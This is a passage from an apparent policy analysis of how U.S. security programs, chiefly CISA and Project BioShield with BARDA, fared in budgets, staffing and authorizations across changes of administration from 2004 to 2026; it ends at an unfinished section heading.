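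The ideology scores came from 2018 research by Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis. More than 1,500 federal executives rated how liberal or conservative agencies' policy views were across Democratic and Republican administrations. The scores measure an agency's reputation among senior officials, not how its employees vote or what it decides. They run from about −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative).

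Each one-point move toward the liberal end of the ideology scale was associated with an increase of 21 percentage points in the probability that an agency had DOGE layoffs, after controlling for staff numbers and budget size. Agencies with larger budgets were also somewhat more likely to have layoffs, while the number of staff made no clear difference. The pattern supports the political alignment explanation, but with only those two controls it can't show that DOGE chose agencies because of their ideology.

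The analysis does not settle whether a security mission protected agencies. The data included military departments such as the Army, but the model had no variable for security work, and Policy Analysis Lab did not report how security agencies scored as a group. If officials saw most of these agencies as conservative, the model could not separate the effect of their mission from that of their reputation. An agency with a security mission and a liberal reputation would be more informative.

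Timing and measurement also limit the result. Bonica posted the analysis a month into the new administration and recorded only whether an agency had layoffs, so an agency that lost a few people counted the same as one that lost half its staff. It also missed buyouts, which removed far more people than formal layoffs, according to personnel figures for the rest of 2025. The scores are too old to capture CISA's reputation by early 2025. Congress created the agency in November 2018, and most of its trouble with Republicans came after that.

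## The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2018 to 2026

CISA lost about a third of its staff between September 2024 and March 2026. Its annual budget fell by only about 9 percent, and Congress never came close to abolishing it. The staff losses came even though the agency has most of the features that ought to make a security program last. It defends federal networks, and helps defend power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure, against foreign governments and criminals. Congress established it by statute without a recorded vote against it, and the president who later cut it had signed that statute.

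### From directorate to agency

The agency began in 2007 as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, an office in the Department of Homeland Security. Its leaders complained that outsiders could not tell from the name what the office did. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 made the directorate an operating agency of the department, on the same footing as the Secret Service, and let it keep most of its duties.

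The House passed the bill by voice vote in December 2017. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent in October 2018, and the House accepted the changes without objection the next month. When Trump signed the act on 16 November, he said the new agency would confront threats from hostile states, criminals and other malicious actors. Nobody in either party objected strongly enough to force a recorded vote, and without one, few members had publicly committed themselves to the agency.

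CISA came through its first change of president easily. Staffing data in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) show that it employed 2,102 people in September 2020 and 3,395 four years later, an increase of more than 60 percent. Its budget rose from about $2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to about $2.9 billion in 2023. (Comparisons that start in 2019 are misleading. The agency's headcount fell by more than a third the following year, but mainly because the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, moved to another part of the department.)

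*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) attributes the agency's early bipartisan support partly to its status as a national security agency after September 2001. That may be right, but other conditions also favored the agency during the Biden years. The president liked it, and in May 2021 criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel.

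### The 2020 election and the dispute over speech

CISA's trouble with Trump began with the 2020 election. On 12 November, nine days after the vote, the agency published a joint statement by the federal, state and industry officials responsible for election systems. They called the election "the most secure in American history" and said there was no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes. Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the presidency, called the statement highly inaccurate and fired Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, on 17 November.

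The firing had little visible effect on the agency at the time, but Trump did not forget it. A person familiar with his thinking told Axios that when Trump hears "CISA," he thinks of Krebs's claims about the 2020 election, not of chemical plants or dams (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*).

Republicans in Congress and the states objected instead to how CISA dealt with online speech. During the 2020 campaign, election officials reported false posts about voting to CISA, which forwarded the reports to social media companies. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2023 report that the agency had strayed from cybersecurity into policing what Americans said. They also accused it of using outside researchers to do what the First Amendment forbids the government from doing itself. The objection has some force even if CISA never ordered a company to do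 anything, because a company may find it hard to refuse a request from part of a department with law enforcement powers. In October 2023 a federal appeals court held that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment.

CISA officials replied that the agency had no power to remove posts and told companies so when it forwarded them. The companies then applied their own rules. CISA did not forward posts in the 2022 elections. Under Biden, the agency maintained that it had never had a censorship program, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA*. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations as of 2023, and that congressional Republicans had asked for this work during Trump's first term. McKay adds that Republicans confused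 CISA's work with other Homeland Security programs, including an advisory board on disinformation that the department disbanded in 2022.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, 6 to 3, without deciding whether CISA's conduct was lawful. It held that the states and individuals who had sued lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to bring the case.

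The security label gave CISA little protection in this dispute. Its critics mostly agreed that foreign hackers were a threat, but they denied that this part of its work had anything to do with hackers, and some came to see the agency itself as a danger to Americans' rights. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearances and ordered a review of everything CISA had done over the previous six years. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported the order and a plan to remove about 1,300 people. It also reported that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the agency, wanted to eliminate it.

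### What presidents requested and what Congress enacted

Congress did not go along with either the abolition or the full cut. The table shows CISA's annual funding in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 3,000 (Biden) | 2,873 |
| 2026 | 2,378 (Trump) | 2,605 |
| 2027 | 2,487 (Trump) | Not settled; stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 |

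For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by $495 million, or 17 percent. Congress cut it by $268 million, a little more than half that amount. McKay gives the enacted cut as around $300 million, which is somewhat too high.

Congress passed that budget on 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. The annual Homeland Security bill funds both CISA and immigration enforcement, and the delay came mainly from a dispute between the parties over immigration enforcement. In January negotiators had released an agreement that included money for CISA to fill "critical" posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The department's funding still lapsed in mid-February, and the bill became law only after lawmakers removed funding for the Border Patrol and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.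 CISA was caught in this dispute because it was part of a security department, and might have avoided it elsewhere in the government.

Sources gave conflicting figures for the cut to the agency's budget in the 2027 request. CyberScoop reported that the White House's budget summary described a cut of $707 million, while another budget document suggested $361 million. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the request was $386 million below the 2025 budget and $118 million below the amount Congress enacted for 2026.

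Some of the difference is due to timing. The administration released its request on 3 April, before Congress had settled the 2026 budget, so it had to compare the request with a temporary funding level. The $361 million also appears to cover only the account that pays for salaries and daily operations. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, that account would fall from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion.

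The $707 million is probably a gross figure, which leaves out increases elsewhere in the agency and work that the administration wanted to move into it. The request would have given CISA many of the programs of a separate Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction. If the $707 million is a gross figure, the $386 million understates the loss to CISA's existing work, because part of the proposed budget would pay for work the agency does not do now. Congress instead broke up that office in the 2026 law and sent its programs to other parts of the department.

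### How many people the agency lost

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. Staff counts are as of the end of each fiscal year unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 2,102 | 3,395 | 3,178 | 2,285 (March 2026) |
| Funded positions | 2,675 | 3,732 | 3,732 | 2,865 (2027 request) |
| Funded FTEs | 2,158 | 3,294 | 3,294 | 2,528 (2027 request) |

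The common statement that CISA lost a third of its workforce is based on its drop from 3,395 people to 2,285. The federal civilian workforce as a whole lost a far smaller share in 2025. Before the cuts, in September 2024, CISA already had about 340 more funded positions than employees.

News reports often describe positions and FTEs as employees. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* reported a proposed fall from 3,292 employees to 2,324, but those numbers were FTEs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 2027 request would reduce the agency to 2,865 employees, but that was the number of positions. CISA had 580 fewer people than that when the administration made the request.

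The request to eliminate 867 positions would not require 867 people to leave, because the administration measured the cut from the 2025 total, and layoffs and voluntary departures had already emptied 301 of those positions. Clark and Mannix (2026) warned in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the proposal could require 900 additional layoffs. That estimate seems too high unless the administration also intended to keep hundreds of the remaining posts vacant.

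The dates of the counts can also mislead. The personnel records suggest that CISA lost only 6 percent of its staff in the year to September 2025 and then 28 percent in the next six months. But employees who accepted the deferred resignation offer could stay on the payroll until the end of that September, so many probably still counted as employed after they had stopped working. Homeland Security's plan for the October 2025 shutdown put CISA's workforce at 2,540, based on data from the end of May. The plan exempted 889 of those employees from furlough so they could work through the shutdown, so the 889 figure is not a count of the agency's staff.

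The president had asked Congress to fund 2,324 full-time-equivalent positions for fiscal year 2026. By the end of March, CISA had 2,285 employees, so it had already shrunk to roughly the size the president wanted before Congress decided whether to fund a larger agency. When Congress passed the budget a month later, it restored nearly half of the money the president had tried to cut, but that did not bring back the employees who had left.

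### Which services shrank

The losses fell most heavily on CISA's work with people outside the federal government. The table separates changes made by late 2026 from those the administration had only proposed. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into an organization's systems to find weaknesses.

| Work | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Election security | End of a program with 14 positions and $39.6 million | CISA announced the end of support in March 2025 |
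| Outreach to industry, other governments and advisory councils | Closure of the Stakeholder Engagement Division, except for one team that would move | Several offices closed before the 2027 request |
| Free assessments for infrastructure operators | End of six types of assessment | Ended in August 2026 |
| Penetration tests | About 240 fewer, a reduction of roughly 60 percent | Proposed for 2027 |
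| Regional field advisers | 71 fewer | Proposed for 2027 |
| Sensors on infrastructure companies' networks | 75 percent less money | Proposed for 2027 |
| Tools that monitor federal networks | $66 million more for procurement | Proposed for 2027 |

The administration proposed cuts to the National Risk Management Center, which studies how a failure in one industry could spread to others, in both its 2026 and 2027 budget requests. Defense One reported that the center would lose 35 positions and $70 million in 2026. For 2027, the administration proposed cutting most of the budget for the center's simulation and analysis arm and more than half of the $64 million for another strategic analysis team, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The threat hunting and vulnerability teams would lose $15.2 million.

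It is harder to tell how much worse CISA now does its job. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) quotes a letter from House Democrats saying that industry leaders and local officials had told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support." The agency also lost the employee behind a project that warned organizations about ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. James A. Lewis, a cyber policy researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that if there was a point at which CISA stopped being functional, the agency had reached it.

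Most of this testimony comes from the administration's opponents, former officials and people who benefited from the services. It is consistent, and some of the services have ended, but no one has published a measurement of how much protection the country lost. Axios, whose sources said CISA had a small part in the response to AI-enabled hacking, also reported that some experts had doubted how well the agency protected infrastructure even before the cuts. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked CISA whether it had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*).

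CISA's election work also depends on trust, because states can choose whether to accept federal help. Clark and Mannix found that some election officials feared Trump had compromised the agency. Even if CISA restored the program's budget within a year, officials might still be reluctant to share information with it.

### The administration's reasons

The White House says both budget requests are meant to return CISA to its "core mission," which it defines as defending federal networks and strengthening critical infrastructure, and to end "weaponization and waste." "Weaponization" refers to the misinformation work that Republicans regard as censorship.

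Some of the proposals fit that explanation. The administration wanted more money for monitoring federal networks, 53 more coordinators to work with states and territories, and 137 posts it called critical. It would cut 63 positions in bombing prevention and school safety, which it regards as jobs for the states. It also expected to save roughly $29 million on two programs for sharing threat information by running their contracts more efficiently. CISA described the assessments it ended in August 2026 as redundant.

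But the speech dispute can explain only a small part of the cuts. The whole election security program made up about 8 percent of the $495 million that the administration proposed to cut for 2026. By the time of the 2027 request, CISA had already ended its work on misinformation. CyberScoop found that the administration had reused the previous year's wording in the budget summary and proposed to close offices that no longer existed.

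Fewer penetration tests and field advisers also seem unlikely to strengthen critical infrastructure, which the administration counts as part of the core mission. The tests find weaknesses in infrastructure operators' systems, and the advisers help utilities and local governments fix weaknesses in theirs. Thompson replied to the 2027 request that nothing justified a $700 million cut during heightened tension with Iran and growing aggression from China. The administration could answer that companies and states should pay for more of their own security, but small water utilities may struggle to do so. Lewis told McKay that some have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time.

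### Signs of rebuilding

By 2026 the administration was trying to reverse some of the staff losses. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans in March to hire more than 300 people, and in August he told a security conference that the agency was "ruthlessly prioritizing" its hiring. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the department had a plan to rebuild CISA over the following year.

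Critics found the hiring plan hard to reconcile with a budget request that would eliminate hundreds of positions. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable." The two plans conflict less than they appear to, because CISA could add 300 people to its March workforce and still have fewer than the 2,865 positions in the request. But the agency would remain much smaller than in 2024, and new employees can't immediately replace people with years of experience and industry contacts.

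In October 2026 CISA adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting on progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The review might show which of the lost services mattered most, though it would have been more useful before the agency let so many people go.

In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to study how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They argued that Congress didn't know enough about the changes, as Geller (2026) reported in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*. The GAO told Greig that it was still deciding whether and when to do the study.

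CISA has also gone without a permanent director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. Trump's first choice, Sean Plankey, waited months for confirmation and withdrew in 2026. The president's hostility to the agency contributed to the delay, but so did Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, who blocked the nomination in April 2025 to make CISA release a document about security flaws in the telephone system. The department removed the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, in February 2026 after a series of scandals, and Andersen took over.

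In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analysis company Palantir. By then the agency had spent nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). At the confirmation hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked LoSapio about the loss of 1,000 people and $385 million. He declined to comment on the state of an agency he did not yet work for (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). But he promised the committee an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

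At the hearing, LoSapio would not say who had won the popular vote in 2020 and declined to call the storming of the Capitol by Trump's supporters on 6 January 2021 an attack, AP's *Trump nominee to lead election security agency* (2026) reports. Wyden and a Republican, Thom Tillis, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*. A hold signals that a senator will object to a quick vote, which forces the majority to spend scarce Senate floor time. LoSapio's chances may be worse after Democrats take control of the chamber in January 2027.

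### Two laws that expired

Two of CISA's legal powers also had expiration dates, and Congress let both lapse. The older one was for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program Congress created in 2006 to keep terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. It allowed Homeland Security to require security plans at about 3,200 high-risk sites, inspect the sites, and check workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist.

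Congress had never made the program permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Paul blocked the Senate's attempt to pass the extension by unanimous consent, and the program's authority expired on 28 July. The Biden administration wanted to keep the program, so presidential opposition doesn't explain why it ended. It ended despite its counterterrorism mission because it needed renewal and one senator could prevent a quick vote.

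CISA kept positions for chemical inspections for nearly three years after it lost the authority to enforce the rules. In April 2026, the administration cited that lapse when it proposed eliminating 223 of these positions in its 2027 budget request, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Judged only by its number of positions, the program would have appeared to survive throughout that time.

The other law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the agency. It protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet about an attack that others could have prepared for.

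The 2015 act was written to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just as the government shut down. Congress revived it in November in the bill that ended the shutdown. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post, reports a second lapse since then, but *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), a post on another blog, mentions only the first. In September 2026 Congress extended the law to 11 December in another stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The law was therefore in force in early December but due to expire within days.

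The cyber threat-sharing law has more support than most security programs. The White House wants a lasting renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense policy bill to extend the law's protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Even so, Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, described a standoff that had already lasted more than a year.

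Paul is again the main obstacle. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The argument over what CISA did about social media posts in 2020 has spread to a law about sharing technical data on cyberattacks. Paul will lose the committee chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, but he can still object to a quick vote, as he did in 2023.

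## Project BioShield and BARDA, 2004 to 2026

Congress funded Project BioShield ten years in advance, which protects a program from later governments about as well as an appropriation can. Later Congresses moved more than a third of the money to other uses and then put the program on yearly budgets. Yet BioShield still buys vaccines and drugs for the national stockpile, and its fiscal year 2026 budget was the largest since yearly funding began. BARDA, the office that runs BioShield, has seen its budget more than double since 2014, although in 2025 the health secretary stopped most of its work on mRNA vaccines.

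### A market with one customer

Nobody catches smallpox any more and very few people catch anthrax, so drug companies had little commercial reason to work on either. This became a political problem in 2001, when anthrax sent through the mail killed five people. Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, described the risks a company faced. Developing a vaccine or drug may take more than ten years and cost more than $1 billion. Even at the fifty largest companies, only about one candidate in six gets through human trials to approval. The US government might be the only customer for a biodefense product, and the company had to guess how much the government would buy and whether a future Congress would provide the money.

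President George W. Bush proposed BioShield in his 2003 State of the Union address. The Senate passed the Project BioShield Act 99 to 0 in May 2004, the House passed it 414 to 2 in July, and Bush signed it a week later. Unlike the act that created CISA, which passed without a recorded vote, this one put nearly every member of Congress on record in favor.

The act lets the government promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. A purchase goes through five steps:

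1. The Department of Homeland Security finds that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat" serious enough to affect national security.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services decides that the country needs a countermeasure and checks whether a suitable one is available.
3. The two departments propose the purchase to the president, who has delegated the decision to the director of the White House budget office.
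4. The health department signs a contract for a set quantity at a set price, up to eight years before it expects the product to be ready.
5. The company delivers the product to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medicines, and the government pays.

A company knew it would have a buyer if it succeeded. But if it missed its targets, the government could cancel the contract and pay nothing, so the company carried the whole risk of failure.

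By law, BioShield can pay for a product only if it addresses something Homeland Security has identified as a material threat to national security. The department had identified 15 such threats by 2013 and 17 by 2026.

The money came from a separate law, the Homeland Security appropriation for fiscal year 2004, which had already placed $5.593 billion in a special reserve fund, according to *Project BioShield*, by the Congressional Research Service. The health department could commit $3.418 billion through fiscal year 2008. From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, it could commit the rest of the fund, plus anything left over from the first amount. Companies considered the fund essential to their participation because payment would not depend on a vote in a later year.

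The act also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize unapproved products in an emergency. The government used that power for flu treatments in 2009 and for the first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. This power needed no reserve fund, and it has probably affected far more people than the stockpile purchases.

### The VaxGen contract

The first BioShield contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine to market, and the contract required the first 25 million doses within two years. The company missed its milestones, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

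Kadlec summarizes the three causes the Government Accountability Office identified. The department awarded the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage and major manufacturing problems remained unsolved. VaxGen took unrealistic risks to meet the schedule, without enough technical staff or other sources of money. Neither side knew at the outset what tests the FDA would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. As a result, much of VaxGen's expensive testing did not address the FDA's questions.

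The government paid VaxGen only about $1.5 million, for security upgrades, and about $877 million went back into the fund. But the country had waited two years for a vaccine that never arrived. In the meantime, the department bought about 29 million doses of an older anthrax vaccine from BioPort, later renamed Emergent BioSolutions, under contracts totaling $691 million.

VaxGen's difficulties pointed to a gap in the law. BioShield promised payment on delivery, which was of little use to a company that ran out of money before it had anything to deliver. People in the industry call this stage the "valley of death," and the small companies most interested in BioShield contracts were the least able to get through it.

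The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created BARDA to pay for the later stages of development and to manage BioShield's contracts. It also let the government pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones. Congress passed the bill earlier in December, before the VaxGen contract was cancelled, and Bush signed it on 19 December, within days of the cancellation. The cancellation therefore can't have caused the law, though Kadlec presents the law as a response to the VaxGen failure. Lawmakers had been hearing about slow progress under BioShield for some time, and VaxGen was the most expensive example.

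The change moved some of the risk from companies to taxpayers. Critics objected that most drug candidates fail, so the government would pay for products it could never use. They also thought companies were better than officials at deciding how to develop a drug. The original BioShield had left drug development to companies, and after two years Congress concluded that this approach wasn't working.

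### Where the reserved money went

Congress can still remove money it has appropriated in advance. *The Project BioShield Act*, a later Congressional Research Service report, found that Congress had removed $2.078 billion, or 37 percent of the original sum, from the fund by December 2012.

| Use | Fiscal years | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure development by BARDA | 2009–2013 | 1,612 |
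| Basic research on biodefense and emerging diseases | 2010 | 304 |
| Pandemic flu | 2009 | 137 |
| Cancelled | 2004–2005 | 25 |

(The total includes an estimate of $202 million for the first half of fiscal year 2013.)

All but $25 million of this left the fund after Barack Obama succeeded Bush in January 2009. There are two reasons to doubt that party conflict was the main cause, although the timing fits the idea that programs lose money when the other party takes over. First, the fund had much unspent money. Congress had expected the health department to commit about $560 million a year, but it averaged only about $290 million through 2012 because few products were ready to buy. Second, most of the money that left the fund stayed within biodefense. BARDA received more than three-quarters of it, and the Obama administration argued that paying for development would give BioShield more products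 to buy later.

Companies nevertheless disliked the transfers. Industry representatives said that investors would be less willing to finance long research projects if Congress kept drawing on the fund meant to reward them. Their complaint was partly about uncertainty, since some companies could apply to BARDA for the transferred money. Still, the fund had been meant to spare companies from relying on annual budget negotiations, and by 2009 they were relying on those negotiations again.

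Congress refused several other attempts to use the fund. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Obama asked to use it to buy flu countermeasures, but House and Senate negotiators refused. A Senate committee strongly urged the administration not to use the money that way. In 2010 the House voted to take as much as $2 billion from the fund to help pay for disaster relief and summer jobs, but the final law did not include the cut. Congress also rejected requests to use the fund to set up an investment company for biodefense start-ups.

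Congress refused to open the fund to flu during a pandemic and kept it for deliberate threats, even though another anthrax attack was only hypothetical. This is some of the better evidence that the security purpose protected the money. But the protection was not reliable, because Congress had moved $137 million to pandemic flu only a few months earlier.

In fiscal year 2010 Congress also moved the BioShield fund from Homeland Security to the health department. Its money now comes from the annual bill that pays for medical research, schools and job training. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* describes that bill as the largest share of nondefense discretionary spending. Politicians justify BioShield as national defense, but it competes for money with cancer research and Head Start (the preschool program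 for poor families) rather than with fighter aircraft.

### Yearly budgets after 2013

The ten-year fund ran out in 2013, and Congress had to decide whether to set up another. A Congressional Research Service report laid out arguments on both sides. Companies wanted several years of guaranteed money, and yearly budgets work badly for these purchases because three products may be ready one year and none the next. But money from the first fund's large unspent balance had already gone to other uses, and the same could happen again. The report suggested a fund lasting more than two years but less than ten as a possible compromise.

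Congress instead chose yearly appropriations but let the department carry unspent BioShield money forward. A 2013 law authorized $2.8 billion for fiscal years 2014 to 2018, the same yearly average as before. Congress appropriated $2.24 billion of that, or 80 percent. In each of the first two years, BioShield received $255 million, less than half its original yearly average.

The table gives regular yearly funding in millions of dollars and excludes emergency money, such as the billions that BARDA received for COVID-19. The figures for 2023 onward match those in the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, the budget document of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that contains BARDA.

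| Fiscal year | President who signed the budget | BioShield | BARDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | 255 | 415 |
| 2015 | Obama | 255 | 415 |
| 2016 | Obama | 510 | 512 |
| 2017 | Trump | 510 | 512 |
| 2018 | Trump | 710 | 537 |
| 2019 | Trump | 735 | 562 |
| 2020 | Trump | 735 | 562 |
| 2021 | Trump | 770 | 597 |
| 2022 | Biden | 780 | 745 |
| 2023 | Biden | 820 | 950 |
| 2024 | Biden | 825 | 1,015 |
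| 2025 | Trump | 825 | 1,015 |
| 2026 | Trump | 850 | 1,050 |

Neither program's enacted budget fell in any of these years, although the White House changed parties three times. BioShield had its weakest years under Obama, just after the reserve fund ended, but also its largest increase, when its budget doubled in 2016. It then grew by about half during Trump's first term. BARDA grew fastest under Biden, after COVID-19 made the purpose of its work clear.

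In 2019 Congress authorized another $7.1 billion for BioShield, this time for the ten years to 2028. Appropriations had previously fallen short of the authorized amount, but from 2019 to 2026 Congress provided $6.34 billion, or about $790 million a year, compared with an authorized average of $710 million. That leaves only $760 million of the authorized sum for the last two years. BARDA's appropriations rose above its authorized level of $612 million a year in 2022. Authorized sums were therefore a poor guide to what either program would receive.

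Annual funding did not keep pace with inflation. The original $5.593 billion averaged $559 million a year. Consumer prices were roughly 75 percent higher in fiscal year 2026 than in 2004, so matching that average would have taken about $980 million ($559 million × 1.75). Congress provided $850 million, about 13 percent less.

The starting year matters, though, because Congress fixed the sum at the beginning and expected the department to spend it over a decade of rising prices. Prices have risen by a little over 50 percent since the middle of that decade, so $559 million then is worth about $850 million now, almost exactly the 2026 budget. BioShield has therefore kept roughly its original size or shrunk somewhat, depending on the starting year. It has much more to spend than it did in practice during its first decade, when the transfers left an average of about $350 million a year for purchases,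 or around $530 million at 2026 prices.

Appropriations do not show everything a department does with its money. In January 2021 the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, reported that health officials had for years spent BARDA money on unrelated costs, a practice some staff called the "Bank of BARDA." These costs included furniture removal, news subscriptions and the salaries of people who worked elsewhere.

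### The preparedness law since 2023

BARDA's authorized funding level expired in September 2023, and Congress has not renewed it. Some related powers lapsed at about the same time. One let the FDA reward companies that won approval for a countermeasure with a voucher for faster review of another product. Companies could sell these vouchers.

BARDA stayed open because the law that created it has no end date. ASPR lists the authorizations of both BARDA and BioShield as indefinite. Congress kept appropriating money, which was enough legal basis to continue, and BARDA's budget rose from $950 million in 2023 to $1,050 million in 2026. CISA's chemical security program fared much worse when its authority expired in 2023, because it needed legal power to inspect private companies, whereas BARDA mainly needs money to pay them.

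Renewal failed for reasons that had little to do with biodefense. In 2023 House Democrats opposed the Republican bill because it did not address drug shortages. A large bipartisan spending deal in December 2024 included a renewal, but Republican leaders removed most of the deal's health provisions after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it.

The latest attempt began on 24 November 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives the sponsors' different reasons for it. Trahan cited measles, flu and the needs of hospitals and local health departments, while Dunn cited Iran's nuclear ambitions and a suspected plague incident in Russia and called stronger biodefense "critical to our national security." Members of each party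 can defend an all-hazards law in the terms they prefer, which may help explain why these programs have kept support in both parties.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, so the sponsors would probably need to attach theirs to a larger bill in December or start again in the new Congress. They argue that the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and manufacturers. That is plausible for a company planning ten years ahead, but appropriations so far show no sign of harm.

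### The cuts requested for 2027

The second Trump administration has asked Congress to reduce both programs. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Program | 2025 | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | Published change | Like-for-like change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | −125 | −125 (15%) |
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | −396 | −290 (31%) |

BARDA's published figures overstate the proposed cut because the request moves its salaries to another budget line. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, a summary of the proposal, reports a reduction of $395.6 million, but about $105 million of that would go to a new line for staff and central costs across ASPR. Without salaries, BARDA's budget would fall from $944 million in 2026 to $654 million in the 2027 request, a cut of $290 million, or 31 percent of the money for developing countermeasures.

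The same change makes BARDA appear to lose all its staff. Its budget shows 268 FTEs in 2026 and none in 2027, while ASPR's total stays at 950.

ASPR expects BARDA and BioShield to produce four newly licensed countermeasures in 2027, the same target as for 2026, but with less money. A product approved in 2027 will have received most of its development money years earlier, so a cut made now would mainly affect approvals in the 2030s. Technical help to manufacturers responds faster to funding changes, and the target for it had already dropped. BARDA helped 80 manufacturers in 2025 and plans to help 45 in each of the next two years.

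The administration justifies its alternative as national security too. It wants to raise ASPR's pandemic preparedness and biodefense line from about $2 million to $327 million, excluding salaries, mainly to run a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines. ASPR argues that the reserve and more domestic manufacturing would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The increase is larger than the proposed cut to BARDA. The request would also end most federal grants for hospital preparedness. BARDA and the reserve both carry the national security label, so Congress can't use it to choose between them.

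Congress rejected a similar proposal a year earlier. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $2.83 billion for ASPR, a cut of 22 percent. The House proposed $3.51 billion and the Senate $3.62 billion, and the final law gave ASPR $3.69 billion, more than either chamber had proposed. The Senate Appropriations Committee had approved its version of the wider health and education bill by 26 votes to 3 (Lynch and Tollestrup 2026, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*). In its summary of the final agreement, the committee described ASPR's money as preparation for "bioterrorism and other public health emergencies."

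The House has begun to follow the same pattern for 2027. Its bill would add $105 million for the research, development and purchase of countermeasures, according to the House Appropriations Committee, which lists the increase under health, national security and border protections. That sum covers several programs, so BARDA's share may be much smaller. ASPR as a whole would receive $3.6 billion, about $44 million less than in 2026, according to *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Countermeasures would still fare better than the bill's total spending on health, labor and education, which would fall by 9 percent.

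The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November. The two chambers still have to agree on a final version.

### The mRNA cancellations

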